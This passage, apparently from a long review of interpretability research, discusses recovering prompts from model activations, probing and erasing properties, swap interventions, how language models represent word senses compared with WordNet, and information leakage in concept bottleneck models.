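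They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no two prompts with the same vector. They counted vectors less than a millionth apart as the same, but the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but a stored vector has a fixed size, such as the 65,536 bits in the earlier counting argument. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. For prompts longer than roughly 3,900 tokens, there are therefore more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector, though nobody is likely to find such a pair by chance.

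Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its vectors. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, and moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. It needs a copy of the model and the vectors at every position, not just one vector.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) gave earlier evidence that a single vector can be enough to recover a short text. Morris and colleagues studied embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to represent whole passages. Their trained model guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, compares it with the target embedding, and revises. On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered none exactly after one round of correction and 40.2% after 20 rounds. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings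 Reveal?* (2026) reports that their strongest setting reached 92%.

None of this shows that a network has learned anything about these details, because the proof of distinctness also holds for random, untrained weights. An untrained network's activations determine whether a remark is ironic, whether it rhymes, and whether it has a prime number of letters, but so does the text itself, which is a string of symbols. (Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on random networks as a similar check.) Calling learned representations "rich" therefore can't just mean that they contain fine details or that some decoder can extract them. To describe an advantage over symbols, "rich" has to refer to which details training made easy to read or which ones the network uses.

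### Erasing a property

To test use, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT's activations and measured the damage. Their procedure starts with a linear probe. If its weights form a vector $w$ of length 1, subtracting

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

leaves a vector that scores zero on that probe. In the invented example of "paper", the direction $(-0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ stood for acting as an organisation. Erasing it turns the vector from the sacking sentence, (0.1, 0.8, 0.6), into (0.448, 0.336, 0.6), and the one from the folding sentence, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), into (0.672, 0.504, 0.1). Both now score zero, but their third entries still differ, so a second probe could tell them apart. The procedure therefore keeps training new probes and erasing their directions until a new one does barely better than guessing the most common label.

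With its activations intact, BERT's last step identified the word at a visible position 94.1% of the time. Erasing the directions that distinguish broad parts of speech cut this to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so the last step evidently relied on something along the part-of-speech directions. By contrast, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but erasing that distinction left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above the original 94.0% on that data.

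Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six is a small sample for a correlation. The results for dependency labels, which describe grammatical relations, show why the random control matters. Erasing the labels removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and left word-prediction accuracy at 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions left it at 12.3%, so most of the damage would have happened without targeting the labels.

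If erasing a property harms the network's performance, we can conclude that later computation depends on the erased directions, or on something correlated with the property and encoded along the same directions. If erasing it does no harm, the network may have used the property in an earlier layer, stored a copy elsewhere, or encoded it in a non-linear way that linear erasure misses. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier on.

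*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) finds the same gap in models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where researchers can calculate exactly how deeply each bracket is nested. Linear probes could read this depth, even on kinds of sequence absent from the training data, but erasing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

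A probe's weights don't show which parts of the activations affect the model's behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe, using a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that influenced what the model did.

### Swapping one value for another

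Erasure shows whether removing a property does damage, but a swap can test a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activations from one run (the source) into the other (the target), and lets the target run continue. Copying a whole vector carries over everything in it, so a test of one distinction has to copy less. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the edited vector is

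$$\hat h = h_{\text{target}} + (w \cdot h_{\text{source}} - w \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,w$$

In this example, the folding sentence is the target and the sacking sentence is the source. Their scores for acting as an organisation are −0.38 and 0.58, so the edit adds 0.96 times the direction to the target's vector, which gives (0.324, 0.968, 0.1). If the network uses this direction as the researcher thinks, it should behave as though the man had folded a company.

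If a swap like this produces the predicted change across many new pairs, that is evidence that the direction carries the distinction and that later layers respond to it. Researchers often don't know the direction beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by adjusting a candidate direction until swaps along it give the desired outputs as often as possible.

Swap tests can have the same problem as strong probes. Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible method of matching activations to variables can align any network with any algorithm. A successful swap found with such a method is not evidence about the particular network, which is a good reason to restrict the search to linear directions.

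### Edits outside the normal range

The edited vector (0.324, 0.968, 0.1) scores like a company, but its third entry is 0.1, whereas the vector from the real company sentence had 0.6 there. Perhaps no sentence produces this combination. If so, nothing in training determined how later layers should respond to it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an edit can produce activations unlike those the network produces naturally. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Swapping one coordinate between the edge points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ can give $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also tested three common kinds of edit in real models, including DAS, and all three moved activations away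 from their natural distribution.

Sometimes this does no harm. If the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the rest of the computation is unchanged. But an unnatural vector might also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. The network could then give the predicted answer through that pathway, and the experiment would look like a success.

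Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately created that situation. They added pathways to four language models that were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an edit pushed activations past their natural maximum. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which of 1.4 million edits had depended on them. When DAS was trained on a task of choosing "he" or "she" with the clearest kinds of added pathway in place, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways.

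On the pronoun task, false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did, so the simplest measures of an edited vector's distance from natural vectors did worse than chance at detecting them. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same output and checking how much of the answer was preserved. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of their activations was unusual.

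The planted pathways show that optimised searches will use such pathways when they exist, but not that this is common. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. The share was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B on a task about matching verbs to subjects, when DAS was kept from using the directions that carry the real signal. The test can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values, so these figures could be too low.

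*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a simpler check that researchers could use in other experiments. Its edits at one position in the text changed the model Gemma 3's stated confidence. Edits at the next position disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. A hidden pathway at the first position could still produce the same pattern.

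### When a representation can be wrong

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets out three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property for a given task. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

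The third condition is the least obvious. Suppose a model is completing "The keys near the cabinet", which needs a plural verb. If the activations that normally record whether the subject is singular or plural have the value for singular, and the model writes "is", then the wrong value explains the wrong verb. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case in a small network that compares inputs. Part of the network treats two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why the final answer is wrong.

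Philosophers disagree about whether the condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that a representation or misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because the resulting claims are less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the condition as redundant in its own account of belief. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that activations can count as mistaken only once someone has specified a task or a usable format. If the format allows only linear decoders, for instance, the best linear decoder's errors can count as misrepresentations.

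The condition that a representation must be able to be wrong still seems worth keeping for the comparison with symbols, because information can be present in a network without meeting it. A vector that only identifies its sentence can't be wrong about whether the subject is plural, since a good enough decoder will always recover the right answer. An ontology entry can be wrong, for example by listing Herald Ltd as the publisher of a newspaper the company closed years ago. A network's activations are comparable with such an entry only if later layers use them as standing for something.

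Most of these tests begin with a label, so they suit distinctions people can already name. A swap requires only two inputs that differ in the relevant way, even if nobody can describe the difference, much as a person can pick out a colour by pointing at a sample.

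## Do language models separate shades of word meaning that dictionaries merge?

The invented vector for "paper" shifted slightly when the man turned out to be reading the front page, although no dictionary lists a separate sense for that use. To check whether such shifts in real models follow meaning, researchers have compared them with dictionary senses and with people's judgements. In models from around 2019, the vectors captured a little of the gradation that sense lists leave out, but the lists predicted people's judgements better than the vectors did. Tests of current models instead mostly measure how often a model picks the right sense from a list.

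### Static vectors, contextual vectors and WordNet

Early word vectors, such as those from the program word2vec, were static, so every occurrence of a word had the same vector. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a model by Arora and colleagues in which a static vector is roughly an average of the vectors for the word's senses, weighted by how common each sense is. If 90% of the uses of "bank" were financial and the rest were about rivers, its vector would lie about nine-tenths of the way from the river sense to the financial one.

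A transformer's activation vector at "bank" depends on the sentence, so researchers call it a contextual word vector. They usually compare two such vectors by cosine similarity, which multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by both vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the invented example, the vector for the folded paper has a similarity of 0.96 with the vector for the folded paper with a front page, and 0.33 with the vector for the paper that sacked its editor.

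Researchers usually compare language models with WordNet, a symbolic database that lists separate senses for English words, each with a short definition. Its distinctions can be very fine. It separates a week that starts on Sunday from any seven consecutive days, and it has 17 senses for the noun "field". But a list of senses doesn't show how close they are in meaning. Linguists call senses polysemous if they are related, like chicken the animal and chicken the meat, and homonymous if they are unrelated, like the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball.

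### The founding studies

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked whether models simply assign each word one of a few sense vectors. Ethayarajh ran sentences through ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, collected the vectors of words that appeared in at least five contexts, and calculated how much of each word's variation a single direction explains:

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

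Here $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ measure, in decreasing order, how far the word's vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. If the share were 1, one static vector could replace all the contextual ones. After subtracting the share for randomly chosen words, Ethayarajh found an average below 5% in every layer of all three models, and concluded that a word's vectors do not come from a fixed set of sense vectors.

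The 5% is hard to reconcile with some of the other figures. In the middle layers of GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, and two uses of the same word were even closer. For vectors of equal length, the share explained can't be lower than their average similarity, so it should be above 60%. Ethayarajh reports about 30% before the subtraction. Perhaps the calculation removed each word's average vector first. If so, the result describes how uses vary around the average and is little evidence of how well the average could replace them.

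A simpler result is more convincing. Words such as "and", "of" and "the" have few senses, yet they had some of the most variable vectors. This is good evidence against the idea that models use one vector for each sense, but it also means that a word's vectors can vary a great deal without much change in its meaning.

Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, therefore compared BERT's vectors with human judgements. They asked 105 students to arrange the WordNet senses of words on a screen, with related senses close together. Each student did this for 14 words from a set of 32. The researchers then averaged BERT's vectors for each sense in SemCor, a collection of texts that people had labelled with WordNet senses, and measured the distances between the averages.

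These distances correlated with the students' at 0.565, compared with 0.062 for random arrangements. For both BERT and the students, homonymous senses were further apart than polysemous ones. So BERT's vectors carry information about relatedness that WordNet's list of senses omits. The correlation was weaker, at 0.345, for words whose uses were spread more evenly across their senses. Nair and colleagues averaged all the uses of each sense, so their result can't show whether BERT draws distinctions within a sense.

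Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, compared individual sentences. They wrote four for each of 112 words, two for each of two meanings, usually changing only one word:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

This gave 672 pairs of sentences, and 77 students rated how related the two uses of the word in each pair were, from "totally unrelated" to "same meaning". BERT's cosine distances had a correlation of -0.58 with the average ratings (negative because larger distances mean less related uses). A typical student's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the other students.

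Trott and Bergen also tested what the vectors add to a dictionary. Two dictionary categories, whether two uses share a sense and whether the word's two senses are homonymous or polysemous, explain 66% of the variation in average ratings. Distances from BERT and ELMo together explain 37%, and combining them with the dictionary categories explains 71%. The vectors therefore track some gradation that the dictionary categories miss, but it adds only five percentage points.

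Compared with people's ratings, the distances also consistently make uses of the same sense look too different and homonymous uses look too similar. Trott and Bergen suggest that people rely on categories, probably fuzzy ones, which shrink differences within a sense and exaggerate differences between senses. This is some evidence against the idea that graded vectors are simply closer to human meaning than lists of senses are.

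The analysis left out three words because neither Merriam-Webster nor the Oxford English Dictionary separates their two meanings. One was "novel", which means a text in "best-selling novel" and an object in "thick novel". These words would have been the most direct test of whether language models separate meanings that dictionaries merge.

### Separating meaning from everything else

A word's vector also reflects its position and grammatical role. Nair and colleagues cite work by Mickus and colleagues showing that BERT's vectors for the same word vary with position. In many natural test sentences, position and grammatical role change along with meaning. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes the pair "She wrote a fascinating novel" and "His idea was a novel solution". The word is a noun at the end of the first sentence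 and an adjective in the middle of the second, so its vectors could differ even if the model represented neither meaning.

The same list includes "The large pen holds many pigs". In a model that attends only to earlier words, the vector at "pen" can reflect "The large" but not "pigs", the word that shows which kind of pen is meant. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) avoids this problem when it applies RAW-C to the Pythia models by using only the 504 noun pairs, where the clarifying word comes first, as in "marinated lamb". It drops verb phrases such as "broke the promise".

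RAW-C's matched sentences keep the target word in nearly the same position and always in the same part of speech. The word before it can still differ grammatically, since "fruit" is a noun and "furry" is an adjective. But this difference should make "fruit bat" look more like "baseball bat" than like "furry bat", the opposite of what meaning predicts. Same-sense pairs were still closer on average, so this kind of grammatical difference probably doesn't explain the result.

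Comparing "bat" with "bat" controls for the word's own frequency, but not for the frequency of nearby words like "fruit" or "furry", or of the two senses. Trott and Bergen collected ratings of which sense dominates so that other researchers can account for sense dominance.

Matched sentences may also explain why two of these studies disagree. BERT's vectors clearly distinguished homonymy from polysemy in Nair and colleagues' data, but not reliably in RAW-C. Trott and Bergen point out that the SemCor sentences in Nair and colleagues' data occur naturally. A real sentence about a flying bat may also mention caves and wings, so the vector for "bat" can reflect the subject of the whole passage as well as the sense of the word.

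Finally, a high similarity score means little without a baseline, because vectors can share a large common component. Adding 5 to every entry of the invented vectors for the folded paper and the company raises their similarity from 0.33 to 0.99 without changing the differences between their entries. Ethayarajh found that even random words in GPT-2's last layer had a similarity close to 1. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (2024) reports that similarities within and between senses in the model Falcon never fell below 0.97, and suggests that the model may fail to tell the senses apart, but a shared component could also produce scores that high.

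These controls make it more likely that the distances reflect meaning, but they don't show that a model uses the distances. Ethayarajh, Nair and colleagues, and Trott and Bergen measured vectors without editing them to see whether the model would then, for example, treat a live lamb as meat.

### Choosing a sense from a list

Recent studies more often test behaviour. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave language models a marked word in context and asked them to choose from its WordNet senses. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 95.6% on 4,861 items. The best older system built for the task scored 85.2%, and always choosing the most common sense would have scored 61.6%. The leading models' results barely changed when the senses were in random order, so these models weren't just choosing the first sense listed.

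Three professional lexicographers also reviewed 363 items on which versions of GPT-5.5 had disputed the existing label, and all three agreed on only 35.5% of them. On the 307 items where at least two agreed, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 chose the agreed sense 65% to 68% of the time. *Inspicio* (2026) similarly reports that even the strongest systems in earlier studies made mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

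Philippov and colleagues then merged similar senses and measured agreement again. The table gives average agreement on the 307 items, corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who is compared | WordNet senses | Merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
| A lexicographer and a model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

With WordNet's full list of senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with each other. With a merged list, the difference was no longer significant. Glite, a dictionary company that employs most of the authors, designed the merged list, but the difference was also not significant with three public lists. Philippov and colleagues attribute the high agreement between models to shared biases, so it isn't good evidence that the models are accurate.

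This test measures whether models can use WordNet's distinctions, but it can't reveal finer ones. In a sentence about "fundamental insights" into cancer, "fundamental" could mean concerning basic principles or having far-reaching effects. One lexicographer chose both, writing, "Both senses fit perfectly." A model's vector might lie between the two senses, but the model has to choose one. We therefore can't tell from a score of 95.6% whether a current model would improve the predictions from RAW-C's categories by more than the five points BERT added.

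### Regular patterns and new uses

Many words share regular patterns of related senses. "Chicken" and "lamb" each name both an animal and its meat, and "school" can mean an institution or a building. Nair and colleagues trained classifiers on BERT's vectors to tell a word's senses apart. The classifiers scored 0.992 for unrelated (homonymous) senses and 0.752 for related (polysemous) ones, where 1 is perfect. The researchers included words with regular patterns, but neither they nor Trott and Bergen report results for the animal and meat pattern separately, so these studies don't show how well BERT handles it.

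Recent models have a mixed record on a similar pattern, in which one word can name either an activity or the document it produces. In a sentence about a study that "focuses on a microbe", all three leading models chose the report sense of "study", as the lexicographers did. For "a 180-page negotiation text", all three chose talks aimed at an agreement, while the lexicographers unanimously chose the activity of negotiating. Merging those two senses of "negotiation" would remove this error. *ConMeC* (2025) covers shifts between places and institutions by prompting Llama and GPT-4o to check whether a word such as "stadium" refers only to a location. These prompts test a model's output, which may differ from the information in its vectors.

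Sometimes one occurrence of a word needs two senses at once. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) describes a text in which somebody throws away a newspaper that had fired their favourite columnist. The model it tested answered as though the discarded copy, rather than the publisher, had done the firing. A few chosen examples from 2024 are weak evidence about current models, but they show that vectors that change with context don't guarantee a sensible reading.

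New uses of words are harder to score because there may be no agreed answer. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) used Phi and Llama to generate situations in which odd sentences would make sense. Sixteen online workers then rated the sentences with and without those situations. The workers' ratings agreed only weakly (rank correlation 0.164), so it would be hard to tell whether a model's gradations matched people's. Models also struggle to identify a word's senses without a list, and *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) considers this task open.

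### What lexicographers can reply

Some lexicographers would say that WordNet is the wrong target. Philippov and colleagues note that Adam Kilgarriff and Patrick Hanks were among the sharpest critics of its fine divisions. In a sample of 100 words with several senses, WordNet averages 4.44 senses per word, while five professional dictionaries average 3.24 groups. Glite's dictionary is for language learners, who need to know that "lamb" can be meat but can manage without separate senses of "say" for speech and writing. A lexicographer can recognize the difference between those two senses and still merge them to suit the reader.

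Sense lists also omit some meanings, which lexicographers can add. One test sentence expressed a wish that political leaders were mute. WordNet's only sense for the adjective "mute" was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to choose a sense. Adding one for keeping quiet would fix this.

Recording how closely a word's senses are related takes more work than listing them. Trott and Bergen showed that a simple classifier could use people's average relatedness ratings to predict whether two uses of a word shared a dictionary sense, with 86.76% accuracy, so such ratings might help lexicographers decide where to divide a word. Nair and colleagues propose adding a continuous measure of relatedness, calculated from a model's vectors, to WordNet. A dictionary could then list the text and the physical copy as two senses of "novel" and give a number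 for how close they are. For the noun "field", which has 17 senses, it would need 136 numbers, one for each pair of senses.

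## How much is lost when a network must decide through named concepts?

Asking a model to pick a dictionary sense restricts its answer but not its internal vectors. Researchers can also build a network that has to express what it detects in an image as a list of named concepts, and then answer from that list. These networks often pass along information that doesn't belong to the named concepts, so comparing their accuracy with an unrestricted network's is a poor guide to whether the concepts contain everything the task needs, or how much they leave out.

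### Putting concepts in the middle

The standard version comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One part of the network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a score for each concept, such as the probability that a bird has brown wings. Another part, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

A user can change a score and see what happens to the answer. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has scored a blemish on an X-ray as a bone spur can correct the score.

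There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts, $f$ learns to answer from the correct concept labels, and the two parts meet only afterwards. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the scores that $g$ actually produces. Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise

$$L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where the $L$ terms measure errors. A small $\lambda$ means that mistakes about concepts cost little, so training can reshape the scores in whatever way improves the answer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) warns that results depend heavily on this choice.

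Koh and colleagues' main test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow photograph got that label, even if the wings were out of sight. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) adds that the processing dropped attributes present in fewer than ten species.

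The independent model identified 76.0% of the birds, the sequential model 75.7% and the joint model 80.1%, compared with 82.5% for an unrestricted network. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the unrestricted network, with a typical error of 0.418 for the joint model and 0.441 for the unrestricted one. Using named concepts seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly, or not at all.

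Later models have tried to do without human labels. In a label-free model, a language model proposes the concepts, and an automatic method matches them to the network's activations. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on CUB and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Type of bottleneck | CUB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.2% | 55.4% |
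| Label-free | 74.3% | 65.2% |
| VLG-CBM, which uses object detectors to ground its concepts | 60.4% | 65.7% |
| Hard concepts (each score is 0 or 1) | 63.6% | 47.4% |
| Logic gates between concepts and answer | 81.1% | 68.5% |

The VLG-CBM figures come from that model's own paper, so the conditions may differ. The comparison also doesn't include an unrestricted network, so it doesn't show the current gap. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that label-free models still tend to trail unrestricted networks in their developers' own tests.

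### A score for completeness

A gap of five points means more on a task where the unrestricted network gets 60% than on one where it gets 95%. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that takes this into account:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy through the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{full accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

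Suppose a network scores 85% in full and 77% through its concepts, and random guessing would score 1%. Its completeness is 0.76/0.84, or about 0.90. Applying the same sum to the bird models, with chance at 0.5%, gives 0.92 for independent training and 0.97 for joint training. (This stretches the definition a little. Yeh and colleagues start from a finished network, keep its later layers, and look for the best way to rebuild those layers' input from the concept scores.)

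Completeness measures a whole set of concepts, and omitting just one can reduce the score to 0. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a task structured like the earlier toy version of irony, where a remark is ironic if the words are kind and the attitude harsh, or the reverse. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only whether the words are kind is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0. Adding the speaker's attitude raises it to 1. A low score may therefore mean only that the list lacks one important concept, so it doesn't show that the network relies on a great deal of unnamed detail.

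Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect completeness to something easier to measure. In their setting, an encoder turns a network's activation vector into concept values and a decoder tries to rebuild the vector from them. They prove that

$$\text{incompleteness} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

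The reconstruction error is how far the rebuilt vectors are from the originals. The fidelity error is how much the network's output changes when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. $L$ is the most that the remaining layers can magnify a difference between two vectors. Incompleteness is the error of the best possible method for recovering the network's outputs from the concept values. Rebuilding the vectors and running the remaining layers on them is one such method, so incompleteness can't exceed the fidelity error.

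For example, if the reconstruction error is 0.1 and $L$ is 3, the concepts can recover the outputs with a typical error of at most 0.3. In tests on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the fidelity error was only about a quarter of the guaranteed limit just before the last layer, and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the output.

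This lets researchers vouch for a set of concepts without concept labels, which suits the dictionaries of unnamed features they extract from trained networks. But Kůr and colleagues count any function from inputs to numbers between 0 and 1 as a concept. The 65,536 predicates that each equal one bit of a stored vector would therefore have zero reconstruction error and perfect completeness. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a separate test for what the concepts mean.

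### What 0.62 can mean

Bottleneck models do start with meaningful names, but their scores can contain information that the names don't cover. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose two species both have brown wings and match on every other listed attribute, but differ slightly in the shape of the head. A bottleneck model that used only the attributes could not tell them apart. But $g$ could encode the difference in head shape in the score for "brown wings", giving one species 0.62 and the other 0.64. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct. Then $f$ can subtract 0.63 from the score, multiply the result by a large number, and output one species if the result is negative and the other if it is positive.

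Joint training strongly favours this trick. Scoring a true concept at 0.62 instead of 0.64 raises the usual measure of error by 0.03. Koh and colleagues' joint model for CUB multiplied concept error by $\lambda = 0.01$, which reduces that to 0.0003, whereas guessing between the two species adds 0.69. The trick also needs only a few concept scores, since eight scores with two distinguishable levels each give 256 combinations, more than enough for 200 species.

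Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained pairs of models that look equally good by the usual standards. On one set of synthetic images, both models had 100% accuracy on the concepts and the task. The researchers then replaced the predicted scores with the true concept values, which should not reduce accuracy. One model lost no accuracy, but the other, trained with a smaller $\lambda$, scored 67 points lower than a final stage trained on the true concepts. It had come to depend on information in its scores that the true values don't contain.

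They also propose a direct measure, based on the mutual information $I$ and entropy $H$ used earlier for probes. For concept $i$, with true value $c_i$, predicted score $\hat c_i$ and answer $y$, the leakage is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

If the two brown-winged species are equally common, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The true attribute gives no information about the species, so $I(c_i;y)$ is 0, but the score identifies the species, so $I(\hat c_i;y)$ is 1 bit and the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure applies the same comparison to the information that one concept's score carries about another concept. Across eight datasets, the first measure's correlation with the damage from substituting true values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) offers another way to check such measures, using synthetic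 data in which researchers control how much information outside the concepts helps to predict the answer.

### Guessing the bird first

Extra information in the decimals can't explain all of these models' accuracy. In independent training, $f$ receives only correct concept labels, so it can't learn what a value like 0.62 means, yet the independent model identified 76% of the birds.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler shortcut. After the majority vote, every photograph of a species has the same list of attributes, and no two species share a list. A network that recognises the species by any means can therefore fill in the whole list correctly without detecting any individual attribute, and $f$ can then look up the species from the list.

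Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the attributes alone can identify a bird. They trained several classifiers on the original labels, which record what one person saw in each photograph, without using the images. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds. The majority-vote labels agreed with the original ones only about 82% of the time, so a model that reported what each photograph showed should also match the majority-vote labels about 82% of the time. The standard bottleneck model's concept predictions matched them 94.8% of the time, which suggests that it was often predicting what the species usually looks like.

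Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 barely changed this. A new classifier trained on the standard model's exact scores identified 69.0% of the birds, and one trained on the rounded scores identified 68.5%. When the researchers trained the bottleneck on the original labels instead, the figures were 57.2% and 52.1%, so rounding did remove some information. Even then, the rounded scores predicted the species better than the human labels did.

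Another experiment restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. Accuracy at identifying birds from the scores was 72% when the network could use the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches of 9 pixels. Some of that loss is probably because small patches don't show enough to judge concepts such as wing shape. Accuracy on the concepts also fell, from 95.8% to 76.2%.

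The patches also showed where each score came from. In the 33-pixel model trained on majority-vote labels, the strongest response for head concepts was close to the head 80% of the time, but for body concepts it was close to the right place only 18% of the time. The model was mostly using the head to predict the body, wings and tail, since the head is a good clue to the species. A "wing pattern" score can therefore be right most of the time and have little to do with the wing. When the model was trained on the original labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

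### Blocking leakage, or allowing it

Hard concepts keep extra information from passing through the decimals of the concept scores, because $f$ receives only 0 or 1. In Vemuri and colleagues' comparison, using them loses about 12 points on CUB and 8 on CIFAR-100. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained models as free of leakage by definition, and their leakage measures are close to zero for these models. But those measures compare the concept scores with the concept labels. If the labels for a species already identify it, a model that guesses the species before the concepts has no leakage by these measures.

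The opposite approach is to accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and add a side channel of unnamed units that $f$ can use along with the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this kind of leakage can be benign. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 extra units identified 73.3% and had concept scores that were almost as good.

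$f$ may learn to ignore the concepts. In the same tests, some models with large side channels hardly responded when researchers corrected their concept scores. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also substitutes the correct concepts during training and penalises wrong answers given with those concepts in place. For each species, the resulting model shared an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the leak-free model. The average was 4.5 between two leak-free models trained from different random starts, and only 2.0 between the leak-free model and a side-channel model without the extra training.

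That is good evidence that the named concepts still work as intended. But nobody knows what the other 500 units do, and accuracy is 26 points higher with them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with the same short list explains no more and gets far more birds wrong, which is fair if the goal is a useful classifier. The gain is also a rough estimate of how much the 22 named concepts leave out. Some of that may be ordinary named attributes, since the usual CUB list has 90 more.

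Concept embedding models make the side channel harder to spot. They give each named concept a vector, which $f$ uses, but show the user only a score for each concept. Saralajew and colleagues found that one such model identified 76.9% of the birds, but a classifier using only the model's scores could identify just 69.7%. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept referred to, the model changed its answer about the species in 19% of cases, but the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user could have learned little from the scores about why the answer changed.

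Vemuri and colleagues kept the list of concepts but changed how the model combined them. A plain bottleneck adds up weighted scores, and, as the irony example showed, no weighted sum can detect that exactly one of two things is true. Their model passes pairs of concepts through logic gates before adding up the scores. For "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", the gate computes $a + b - 2ab$, the same expression that made irony readable. With gates, accuracy on CUB rose from 75.2% to 81.1%.

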